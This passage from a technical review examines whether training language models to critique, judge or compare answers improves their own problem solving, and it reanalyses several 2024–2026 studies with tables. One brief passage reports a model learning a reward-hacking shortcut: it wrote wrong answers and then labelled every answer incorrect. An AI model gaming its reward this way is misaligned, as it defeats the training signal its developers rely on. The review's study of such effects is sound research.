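Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested this by changing only the critiques. Their method gives a model a question, its own earlier answer and a teacher's critique, and trains it to produce the teacher's corrected answer. At test time the model gets only the question. Because the model is trained to use critiques but not to write them, the experiment provides no direct evidence about training an overseer.

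The training data covered about 10,000 problems with three kinds of critique. The first kind identified the actual error, the second came from an unrelated problem, and the third was one generic sentence used every time. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Critique | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Specific but irrelevant | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
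| Generic | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

Irrelevant critiques clearly hurt performance on AMC 2023, so the model was not simply ignoring the text. The advantage of relevant critiques over generic ones is less certain. With relevant critiques, the model scored higher on all three tests, by 1.5 points on MATH-500, two questions on AMC 2023 and between one and two questions on AIME 2024, but tests this small can't establish the size of the effect.

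### Effects beyond mathematics

Wang, Yue and Chen also looked for gains outside mathematics. Training on critiques raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. These tests aren't very far from the training data, since about a third of WebInstruct covers physics, chemistry, business and other subjects. The paper doesn't report how SFT on GPT-4o's answers did on either test.

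The paper compares training on critiques with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers using two tests of general usefulness. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, training on critiques raised the score from 26.6% to 33.5%, but the best SFT run reached 32.8%. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended conversation out of 10, it raised the score from 4.79 to 6.49, compared with 5.41 for the best SFT run. The MT-Bench result is the paper's best evidence that training on critiques has broader benefits than training on solutions.

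Those results did not carry over to a model that already followed instructions well. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original GPT-4o critiques, and its IFEval score fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. SFT on answers from a larger Llama model left the score at 77.5%. They attribute the fall to format drift, in which a model trained to write critiques stops giving answers in the expected form. The two findings could differ because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had little instruction-following ability to lose. According to the project page for the one-problem study, there was also some overfitting to the critique data by step 50, though the example answer shown there was still correct.

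The advantage in maths nearly vanished on Llama too. The model averaged 41.3% on five tests before training, 43.5% after training on GPT-4o's critiques and 43.7% after SFT on the larger Llama's answers. When the larger Llama wrote the critiques, the average was 41.5%. Yet training on GPT-4o's critiques raised the model's MMLU-Pro score from 31.2% to 40.8%, so it helped with something beyond maths.

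Kapusuzoglu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they did not reproduce the original settings. They used 64 examples per update instead of 512, so they made many more updates. Such choices affect the outcome. When they raised the learning rate to the value Wang, Yue and Chen had used, the average score of critique-trained models fell from 39.3 to 30.1. With a different set of maths questions, training Llama on critiques did beat training it on the teacher's answers, by 45.5% to 43.4%. The advantage of critiques over solutions seems real in some set-ups but not dependable outside Qwen base models.

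### Models that already reason at length

Many newer models learn from long worked reasoning. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call SFT on such reasoning a crucial foundation for the models that now do best on complex problems. Short critiques are poor training data for these models. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on the WebInstruct critiques, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. The model's own long critiques had raised the same score to 60.2%, so the harm probably came from imitating a short style of reasoning rather than from critiquing itself. Wang, Nie and colleagues likewise report "mixed results" on models already strong at reasoning, and SFT on critic data also failed in the vision models of *LLaVA-Critic-R1*.

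Learning from critiques also doesn't guarantee that a model can check itself. Wang, Yue and Chen asked their trained model to criticise its own solutions at test time and try again when it found a fault. On MATH, this scored slightly lower than answering once at every sampling temperature they compared. The model missed real errors and rejected correct answers. So its better problem solving can't have come from a reliable ability to check its work, at least not one it could use on request.

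Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, trained for that habit explicitly. They used 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary long solutions and the rest critiques, followed by a corrected solution where the first answer was wrong. At test time the model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, stopping when it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit. Because they also scored the first answers, their results separate direct transfer from the run-time gain. These are the scores on AIME 2024, in per cent:

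| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT on the same problems | First answer | After one round of critique | Final setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 56.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 66.4 (up to three rounds) |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.1 | 74.6 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 (one round) |

For the smaller model, almost all of the gain came from critique at run time. Three rounds also nearly doubled the amount of text the model generated, so a fair comparison would let the plain SFT model generate as much. The larger model's first answers scored 3.1 points higher than plain SFT, a difference of about one question. *Critic-CoT* (2025), which also trains models to critique step by step, similarly found large gains from filtering out invalid solutions or revising them, and concluded that critiquing and solving reinforce each other.

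Xu and colleagues found an apparently larger direct gain on GPQA, where the smaller model's first answers scored 33.3%, compared with 24.2% after plain SFT. But they measured the untrained model at 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Wang, Song and colleagues measured the same model at 47.1% on GPQA's Diamond subset. Much of the gain may therefore reflect a problem with how the model generated or formatted its answers.

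Without the ordinary solutions, the smaller model's average over five tests fell from 61.9% to 52.8%, below the 53.9% from plain SFT, even with critique at run time. Xu and colleagues think that a model trained only on critiques loses some of its ability to answer directly. Wang, Yue and Chen, by contrast, had found that adding 50,000 good solutions to the critiques lowered a base model's average from 57.1% to 54.8%. A developer who starts from a model that already reasons well may therefore need to include ordinary solutions to keep SFT on critiques from making the model worse.

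## Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong verdicts

Verdict training rewards a model only for correctly judging whether an answer is right or wrong, while the more common solution training rewards it for producing correct answers. Because reinforcement learning gives the model no teacher to copy, if it solves more problems after verdict training, the improvement can't have come from a stronger model's critiques.

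### Training a model to mark its own answers

Chen and colleagues gave verdict training to three Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 maths problems, then judged a balanced selection of 128 of those answers, eight times each. After 1,000 steps, they compared each model with a copy that had done 1,000 steps of solution training. The scores are percentages averaged over six maths tests, with 16 answers per question.

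| Parameters | Accuracy after solution training | Accuracy after verdict training | Tokens per answer, solution training | Tokens per answer, verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Verdict training roughly matched solution training, which is surprising because the models were never rewarded for solving problems. But its lead shrank as model size increased and became a small deficit at 7 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, the only one of the six tests newer than the models, the largest model scored 11.7% after verdict training and 18.1% after solution training, a gap of about two questions.

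### What the untrained models scored

A tie with solution training shows little unless solution training itself improved the models. The main results table doesn't include scores for the untrained models, but Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives their scores on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes.

| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, on MATH | 55.2 | 65.9 | 75.5 |
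| After solution training, on MATH-500 | 53.7 | 59.6 | 70.9 |
| After verdict training, on MATH-500 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 74.7 |

The verdict-trained models show no gain on this comparison, scoring 0.3 to 0.8 points below the published scores of the models they started from. Solution training seems to have made the models worse, by 6.3 points in one case. The comparison is rough, however, because a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. Chen and colleagues also sampled their answers partly at random and cut them off at 10,240 tokens, either of which could lower a score.

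Their majority-vote test, which includes the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, suggests that their set-up was indeed harsher. The untrained model scored only 52.2% on MATH-500 with 32 votes, three points below Alibaba's figure, although voting normally raises a score. Some of the gain reappears when the trained models are compared with the untrained model in this test. Verdict training raised the majority-vote score by 3.0 points on MATH-500, 3.4 on the olympiad problems and 1.9 on Minerva, and left AIME 2025 unchanged at one question in 30. Solution training raised the first three scores by only 1.0 to 2.0 points.

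The comparison is fuller for the largest model because *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured its untrained version on the same six tests.

| Test | Untrained | Solution training | Verdict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 19.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 18.1 | 11.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| MATH-500 | 77.1 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Minerva | 34.9 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
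| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Average | 37.2 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Verdict training raises the average score by 1.2 points, and solution training raises it by 1.7. Both trained models score nearly ten points lower on Minerva. Because the drop is the same for both, I would not attribute it to either kind of training without first ruling out a difference in grading.

 Without Minerva, the gains are 3.4 and 4.0 points. On AIME 2025, verdict training gained about one question and solution training about three.

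The remaining gain is between 1 and 3.5 points. Chen and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with random rewards for its verdicts, so even this gain may not come from learning to check.

The saving in tokens also depends on the starting point. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, reports that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 635 tokens per answer on MATH-500, compared with 783 after verdict training and 2,437 after solution training. Verdict training therefore didn't shorten the model's answers, but it lengthened them far less than solution training, which made them almost four times as long.

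### Two studies that report the starting score

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared verdict training, solution training and both together in three model families. In the paper's terms, a first-order rollout is a set of answers to one question, and a second-order rollout is a set of critiques of one answer. The base models often failed to end a critique with a usable verdict, so the team first used supervised fine-tuning on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5. After that, the reward for each critique depended only on its verdict. The scores are averages over five maths tests.

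| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Verdicts only | Solutions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |

Verdicts alone improved every model, by 5.1 to 8.4 points, but solution training gained two to four times as much.

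Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The smallest Qwen model began at 14.6% on GSM8K, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 68.5% for the same base model with four worked examples in the prompt. Much of its improvement probably came from learning to answer in a form that the grader accepts. Llama's results are more reliable because it began at 84.2% on GSM8K, close to its published score of 84.5%. Verdict training raised that score to 87.6% and its MATH-500 score from 48.2% to 55.6%. Shao and colleagues had found that random rewards do almost nothing for this model, so its gain is the best evidence that verdict training can improve problem solving outside the Qwen family.

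The same Llama model reached 72.3% on MATH-500 with solution training, so verdict training was no substitute for it. The near tie that Chen and colleagues found may be due more to a weak solution-training run than to the effectiveness of verdict training.

Yang and colleagues used a fixed set of answers for their verdict-only runs. When they had the model judge its own fresh answers, it appeared to learn a shortcut of writing wrong answers and then calling everything incorrect. Chen and colleagues' filter makes this harder because it discards problems for which none of the answers are right.

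*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and tested it well beyond mathematics. The method trains the model for 145 steps to judge maths solutions, then for 105 steps to solve maths problems. For comparison, one copy went through only the judging stage, and another was trained to solve problems for 250 steps.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Verdicts only | Solutions only | Verdicts, then solutions |
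|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five maths tests, average | 74.0 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 63.0 | 66.9 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.6 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 86.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.4 | 61.4 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 86.8 | 87.4 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.6 | 87.3 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| Five other tests, average | 74.5 | 77.8 | 73.7 | 78.1 |

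Verdict training and solution training raised maths scores by about the same amount. Outside maths, verdict training raised all five scores, by 3.3 points on average, while solution training lowered four of them. Duo and colleagues treat the model trained only on verdicts mainly as a failed shortcut, because it does worse in maths than the two-stage model. But its gains over the model before reinforcement learning are the strongest sign so far that practice at judging can improve performance on very different tasks.

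The study still covers only one model, from the Qwen family, and has no random-reward control or repeated training runs. The starting model had also just been through SFT on long worked reasoning, which may have weakened abilities such as following instructions. If so, training it to judge might have restored those abilities instead of adding anything new. Scores from before the SFT would help settle this, but the study doesn't include them.

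The judging stage changed how the model wrote, making its text steadily less predictable to the original model, while solution training left the text about as predictable as before. Judging barely changed the length of maths answers, which averaged 22,600 tokens at the start and 22,400 after judging. They fell to 14,800 only after the second stage.

### Verdicts without written reasoning

A model that reasons before giving a verdict often has to solve the problem first, so training on verdicts could also be practice at solving problems. *VeriThinker* removes the written reasoning and uses SFT instead of reinforcement learning, on about 340,000 pairs of a question and a worked solution. The model learns to respond with one of two fixed sentences, either that every step is correct or that there may be a mistake. The training loss covers only the tokens of that sentence, so the model never practises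 writing a solution.

Models that normally give short answers still improved on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 78.6% to 80.2%, and two maths models went from 77.0% to 80.2% and from 85.0% to 87.6%. Any one of these gains is small enough to be chance, but all three models also improved on GSM8K, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. If the gains are real, rehearsing written solutions can't explain them.

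The method was mainly meant to shorten the answers of models that reason at length, which often recheck steps that were already right. On three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it cut the reasoning by 24% to 34%. Chen and colleagues say it sometimes slightly reduces accuracy. The Llama-based model fell from 90.6% to 89.9% on MATH-500 and from 30.1% to 29.7% on AIME 2025, and the largest Qwen-based model lost 0.2 points on MATH-500. But the average score over three tests rose for all three models, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. SFT on short solutions, which shortened the text by a similar amount, lowered their average scores by 4.8 to 8.9 points.

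*VeriThinker* also includes a random-label control, which most of this literature lacks. Answers did not get shorter when the labels were unrelated to whether the solutions were correct. They did get shorter when the team swapped the two sentences, so that right solutions received the suspicious one, and when the responses were just "North" and "South". The shortening depended on the model learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones, whatever it called them.

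The researchers also tested when the models write "Wait", a word that often begins a recheck. They took the opening part of correct solutions to 50 problems, then made a second version of each with a planted error, such as 3 × 7 = 27. After verdict training, the model was much less likely to write "Wait" after a correct opening and about 1% more likely to do so after a faulty one, so it had become more selective about rechecking. SFT on short solutions made "Wait" less likely in both cases.

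### Does the transfer run only one way?

Chen and colleagues report that learning to check solutions improves a model's ability to solve problems, but learning to solve problems does not improve its checking. They asked their models to judge solutions written by a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and measured the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Parameters | Untrained | Solution training | Verdict training |
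|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

On average across the three models, solution training barely changed checking scores, while verdict training raised them by about nine points. This difference comes from the two smaller models. In the largest, solution training improved checking by 4.4 points and verdict training by 5.0. The smallest model started below chance, which suggests a bias towards one verdict, so part of its large gain may come from losing that bias.

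An asymmetry is plausible because verdict training can reinforce any solving that goes into a verdict, but solution training doesn't do the same for checking. A model that solves a problem at the first attempt earns its full reward without having to check its work or judge a finished solution. Chen and colleagues also cite research suggesting that much of the checking models write during their reasoning has little effect on the final answer.

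The planted-error test supports part of this account. Solution training barely increased how often models recovered from mistakes in a half-finished solution, while verdict training increased it substantially. Both kinds of training led to similar accuracy on ordinary problems, so better solving alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

Other experiments found that solving does help checking once a model is also learning to give verdicts. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used SFT to train Gemma models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution was correct, in some versions after a written check. The training loss, the quantity that SFT minimises, had two parts:

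loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions

where λ sets the weight of the solutions. Adding correct solutions improved verification on every task, although too many of them made it worse. In the other direction, adding written checks to solution training improved solving. The measure of solving was whether at least one of several answers was right, which is more lenient than accuracy on a single answer. The improvement was larger on word-manipulation tasks, where a program wrote flawless checks, than on school maths, where a language model wrote them.

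Yang and colleagues found the same with reinforcement learning. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 73.8% correct verdicts after training on verdicts alone and 78.6% after training on both solving problems and giving verdicts. The other four models also judged better after training on both. In *VeriThinker*, too, the models that solved more problems gave more accurate verdicts after the same training. Most likely, solving ability helps a model check solutions, but the benefit appears only after some practice at giving verdicts.

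Rewarding better critiques links solving and judging even more closely. When the reward depends only on the verdict, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound critique, so Yang and colleagues added a bonus when the model, given its own critique, revised the answer correctly. The bonus improved both skills. It also favours critiques that explain how to solve the problem, so a developer who uses it to get more informative critiques is partly rewarding problem solving.

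### Adding verdicts to solution training

Developers can combine verdict training with solution training, and Chen and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. Verify-Init trains the model on verdicts for 400 steps, then on solutions for 600. Verify-Alter alternates between the two throughout and has the model judge the answers it has just produced. Chen and colleagues compared both with an existing method that mixes the two tasks within every step.

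| Parameters | Solutions only | Verdicts only | Mixed in every step | Verify-Init | Verify-Alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Verify-Alter beat solution training at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. It also avoided most of the largest model's drop in score on AIME 2025, reaching 17.7% compared with 12.5% for Verify-Init. For the two smaller models, Verify-Init did no better than training on verdicts alone, so its 600 steps of solution training added nothing. This is another sign that the solution training in this study was weak.

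The best way to combine the tasks is unclear. Mixing them in every step hurt the largest model here, but when Yang and colleagues did the same, joint training beat solution training by 2.2 to 2.8 points in all five models. Duo and colleagues tried a mixed first stage in place of pure judging. It scored about the same in maths (79.7% against 79.8%) but lower outside maths (an average of 75.0% against 78.1%). These gains also required extra compute. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their joint training converges more slowly than solution training, so their comparison uses equal data but not equal compute.

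Mixed training also depends on balanced labels. Let p be the share of right answers among those the model judges, R the chance that it recognises a right answer, and W the chance that it recognises a wrong one. The share of correct verdicts is then

p × R + (1 − p) × W

If p is below one half, the model gets more reward by calling more answers wrong, which raises W at the expense of R. In one run by Yang and colleagues, p was about 0.1 early in training, so a model that called every answer wrong would have been right about 90% of the time. Keeping one right and one wrong answer per question removes this incentive. It raised verdict accuracy from 74.9% with unbalanced sampling to 78.6%, and solution accuracy from 57.3% to 59.3%.

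*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from maths to programming. It trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 23,000 programming problems and turned 20% of them into judging tasks. The programs to be judged came from a model that solved fewer of the problems than the 4-billion-parameter model did, so the trained models were not learning from a stronger solver. For the other 80%, the model wrote its own program, and the reward was the share of tests the program passed.

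| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Solutions only | 20% verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 4 billion | 54.2 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Average of the coding tests, 4 billion | 44.8 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Four logic tasks, 4 billion | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, 8 billion | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| Average of the coding tests, 8 billion | 48.0 | 49.8 | 51.5 |

The LiveCodeBench scores are probably a little too high, because Ruan and colleagues used that test to choose which saved version of each model to report. The four logic tasks don't have this problem. They come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, and include zebra puzzles and calculations with times. The version with verdicts beat solution training on all of them, by 3.5 to 4.5 points, although all its training was in programming. As in the study by Duo and colleagues, verdicts seem to help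 on tasks somewhat different from the training material.

The trained model's score did not improve when its own judgments were used to choose among its finished programs. Ruan and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model write ten programs for each problem and judge each one 64 times, then kept the program with the most favourable verdicts. They conclude that the benefit comes from better reasoning before the model answers. Its reasoning did become longer on LiveCodeBench, whereas *VeriThinker* found that reasoning became shorter in maths.

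Larger shares of verdicts worked less well. With half the data as verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.2% on the coding benchmarks. Training on verdicts alone left it at 44.5%, below the 44.8% it had scored before this training, and lowered its score on the hardest benchmark from 20.9% to 17.6%. Ruan and colleagues suspect that too much judging pulls a model away from producing complete solutions. Their labels may also have been noisier than those in maths, because they counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. A model that found a real bug could therefore still lose its reward.

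## Learning to judge which of two answers is better

Verdict training needs an answer key, and many tasks people want to oversee don't have one. There is no answer key for describing a photograph, for example, but most people can say which of two descriptions is better. Developers already collect such preferences in bulk for RLHF. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang and colleagues used a collection of these preferences as rewards for reinforcement learning to train a better judge, and found that the judge also became better at answering questions itself.

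### Training on 40,000 preferences

The starting model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, accepts images and video as well as text. Each of the roughly 40,000 training examples has an image, a question about it, answers from two different models, and a label marking the better answer or a tie. People supplied some of the labels and GPT models the rest. Wang and colleagues discarded the collection's long explanations, in which GPT compared the answers on five criteria, so that the model would have to find its own way of comparing answers.

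Without the explanations, the model can copy very little from GPT. A label with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 40,000 labels carry at most about 63,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. Knowledge copied from GPT, the main worry with written critiques, therefore can't explain much here.

The reward for each attempt is

reward = 0.9 × choice + 0.1 × layout

where choice is 1 if the model picks what the label says, and layout is 1 if the model puts its reasoning between two markers and its final choice in a box. Otherwise each is 0.

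The layout term affects training more than its weight suggests, because Group Relative Policy Optimization divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at an example make the wrong choice, but seven have the right layout. Those seven get a reward of 0.1 and the other gets 0, so the mean is 0.0875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The attempt with the wrong layout gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others get about +0.38, the same as if layout were worth a full point. Training therefore teaches the layout thoroughly, which makes a format-only control essential.

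### What the 5.7% figure measures

The study reports an average gain of 5.7% across 26 tests. This is a relative gain; the average score rose 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38. The average leaves out two tests of computer use, and two of the remaining 24 tests measure judging, which the training was meant to improve. The individual starting scores average 54.04, slightly below the reported 54.28.

Averages over the other 22 tests, calculated from the individual scores, measure problem solving better. The table compares the judge with the untrained model, a format-only control, and ThinkLite-VL-7B, which is the same starting model after reinforcement learning on about 70,000 problems in maths, natural images and charts.

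| Tests (number) | Untrained | Untrained, told to reason first | Format-only | Trained to judge | Trained on problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Image reasoning (9) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Charts (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| Video reasoning (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| All 22 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

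Training to judge added 3.0 points, almost as much as training on problems. These averages include MMHal, which is scored on a smaller scale (about 3.8 here), and without it the gain is 3.2. Format-only training added 0.6 points, so format accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Telling the untrained model to reason first improves its results on some groups and worsens them on others. With the better prompt for each group, its average is 54.1 and the gain from judging falls to 2.3 points.

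The judge beat the format-only model on 20 of the 22 tests and tied on another, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the remaining difference between them. The difference could still come from a lucky training run, because the study reports results for only one run.

### Video and computer use

The training examples contained only still images, yet the largest gain was in video reasoning, at 6.9 points. Telling the model to reason first produced 3.0 of those points even before training. The remaining 3.9 points are good evidence that the training transferred to an unfamiliar kind of input, though they come from only two tests. Both tests were released at about the same time as the starting model, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

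Results on two of the newest image tests are less encouraging. On ZeroBench, the judge's score rose from 13.7% to 16.5%, but so did the format-only model's. On VisuLogic, the judge's score rose from 26.9% to 28.0%.

Computer use is even further from judging answers about photographs. It requires a model to operate desktop programs in OSWorld and websites in Online-Mind2Web over many steps. The judge's score rose from 2.7% to 3.5% on OSWorld and from 14.0% to 16.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a few extra tasks on each. These gains are too small to be evidence that the model became a better agent.

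The results do show that the model could still operate a computer after training to judge. ThinkLite-VL-7B and three other models trained on problems all scored zero on OSWorld. They may have stopped issuing commands in a usable form, since all four scored zero and ThinkLite-VL-7B still scored 15.3% on Online-Mind2Web. Training ThinkLite-VL-7B on the preferences afterwards did not restore its OSWorld score.

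### Sharper perception, or more practice?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the layout reward, which makes the model reason before it answers, and partly to comparing answers, which makes it examine the image more closely because one answer often mentions something that isn't there. ViCrit, which trains models to find a planted error in a description of an image, relies on a similar idea. The scores on general image questions fit this account. Reasoning before answering and format-only training both lowered them, while training to judge raised them by 2.1 points. But training on problems raised them by 1.6, so sharper perception isn't unique to judging.

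The format-only control does not rule out the possibility that some of the extra gain came from continued training of almost any kind. Once every attempt has the right layout, all the rewards in a group are equal and the model stops learning from them, whereas preference labels keep producing unequal rewards for much longer. Similarly, coin-toss rewards helped more than layout rewards in the experiments of Shao and colleagues. Shuffling the preference labels would test this possibility. *VeriThinker* included a control of that kind for its verdicts, but Wang and colleagues did not run one for their preferences.

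Results from other starting models are weaker. The team repeated the training on two versions of MiMo-VL, a model that already reasons at length, and on Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Leaving out the judging tests, the MiMo-VL models gained 0.9 and 1.1 points. The Llama model gained 1.2 points over 20 tests, with more than half of that coming from MathVision and MMMU. None of these models has a format-only run. Since format alone added 0.6 points on Qwen, only a small part of a one-point gain can be confidently credited to judging.

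### Imitation, order and overtraining

For comparison, Wang and colleagues used SFT to train the same starting model to imitate GPT explanations like those they had discarded. Three runs used a larger set of 113,000 examples, and a fourth used only the 40,000 pairs. The overall average, including the judging tests, barely changed, ending between 53.6 and 54.4 across the four runs. Scores rose on image reasoning and video and fell on charts and general image questions, as they did when the untrained model was told to reason first. Imitating GPT's judgments seems to have added almost nothing to the effect of that instruction.

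Reinforcement learning after SFT raised the overall average to between 55.4 and 56.1, still below the 57.4 from reinforcement learning alone. A developer who starts by training on written judgments, as many do, may therefore get less direct transfer than one who skips that step.

The team also tried combining the preferences with ThinkLite's problems.

| Reinforcement learning on | Solving (22 tests) | Judging (2 tests) |
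|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Preferences | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Problems | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both, mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Preferences, then problems | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Problems, then preferences | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training on problems lowered the model's judging score by 4.1 points. The other models trained on problems also judged worse than the untrained one. Vision-R1 averaged only 32.3%, well below what guessing between two options should achieve, so it may often have failed to give a usable verdict. Training on problems after preferences also erased 5.2 of the judging points the model had gained.

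In the vision study, the best solver learned from problems first and preferences second. For text, Duo and colleagues found that the reverse order, judging first and solving second, beat training on either alone. The two studies differ in many ways, including the starting model and what counts as a good answer, so they don't establish which order is better. The trained models in the vision study also differ by at most two points, based on single runs.

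During training, judging and solving improved together for about 200 steps. Solving peaked near step 350 and then declined, while judging fluctuated. Wang and colleagues present the shared rise as evidence that the two abilities are linked, but two scores can rise during the same run for unrelated reasons. The later decline in solving is more informative, because it suggests that practice at judging doesn't keep improving problem solving.

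### Choosing among 128 answers

A model that can answer and judge can also pick the best of its own answers. On five tests, Wang and colleagues had their judge write 128 answers to each question, then compare them in pairs until one remained, which takes 127 comparisons.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 54.9 |
| The most common of 128 answers | 58.3 |
| The untrained model picks from the 128 | 59.4 |
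| The trained judge picks from the 128 | 64.0 |
| Counted as right if any of the 128 is right | 93.9 |

Picking among its own answers raised the trained model's score by 9.1 points, 4.4 of which the untrained model could have supplied. This gain is indirect and requires far more computation at run time. Direct transfer on these five tests was 5.6 points, or 3.4 if the untrained model reasons first. Training to judge had worked unusually well on these five tests, so neither figure represents all 22.

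The last row is a poor guide to how much better a judge could do, because many of the questions are multiple choice and 128 attempts will usually include the right option by luck.

Selection also reversed the order of the two best models. The model trained on problems and then preferences gave better single answers, averaging 57.2. But when each model picked from 128 of its own answers, the model trained only on preferences, which was the better judge, scored slightly higher, averaging 64.0 against 63.5.

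### Judging and solving the same questions

The judges and problem solvers that nearly tied in *LLaVA-Critic-R1* were trained on different material. *PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a tighter comparison, with the same starting model and the same 800 questions. The questions are about videos of robots and people handling objects, such as what the person should do next to cook the vegetables. In one run the model answered the questions, and in another it judged pairs of answers to them, one right and one wrong. Both runs lasted 380 steps.

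| Reinforcement learning | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 51.6 |
| Judging only | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| Solving only | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| Solving, then judging with rewards for its own answers | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Training on judging raised problem-solving scores by 2.8 points, about a third of the 8.8 points gained from training on problem solving directly. Even the 2.8-point gain is uncertain, because the untrained model's scores on the parts of the problem-solving test come from earlier papers, which may have used different prompts. Training on problem solving raised judging scores by only 1.1 points.

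PhyCritic's score, in the last row, combines any transfer from judging with the effect of direct training in solving problems. The model first spent 80 steps solving problems, which raised its score to 61.8. For the next 300 steps, it had to answer each question before judging other answers, and its own answer counted for 0.2 of the reward, against 0.7 for the judgment. Xiong and colleagues also tried weaker versions of this second stage. The model reached 62.6 when it didn't have to answer first, and 63.5 when it had to answer first but got no reward for being right. So most of the small improvement over 61.8 remained without any direct reward for solving in the second stage, but differences of this size from single runs may be chance.

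The order of these scores is consistent with the idea that judges improve by practising problem-solving as they judge. PhyCritic also judged correctly much more often when its own answer was right, and training strengthened that association. In this study the better answer is the correct one, so solving the problem is the natural way to judge. A model has less reason to solve the problem when it is judging style or helpfulness.

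A model's score at solving problems can even fall as it gets better at judging answers. Xiong and colleagues tested UnifiedReward-Think, which another team had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning on general preferences about images. Its score on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging, rose from 53.2% to 73.8%, while its score on the physical reasoning problems fell from 54.3% to 51.8%. That drop may be too small to show that the training did harm, but the 20-point gain in judging clearly didn't carry over to solving these problems.

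### Is judging a general ability in text models?

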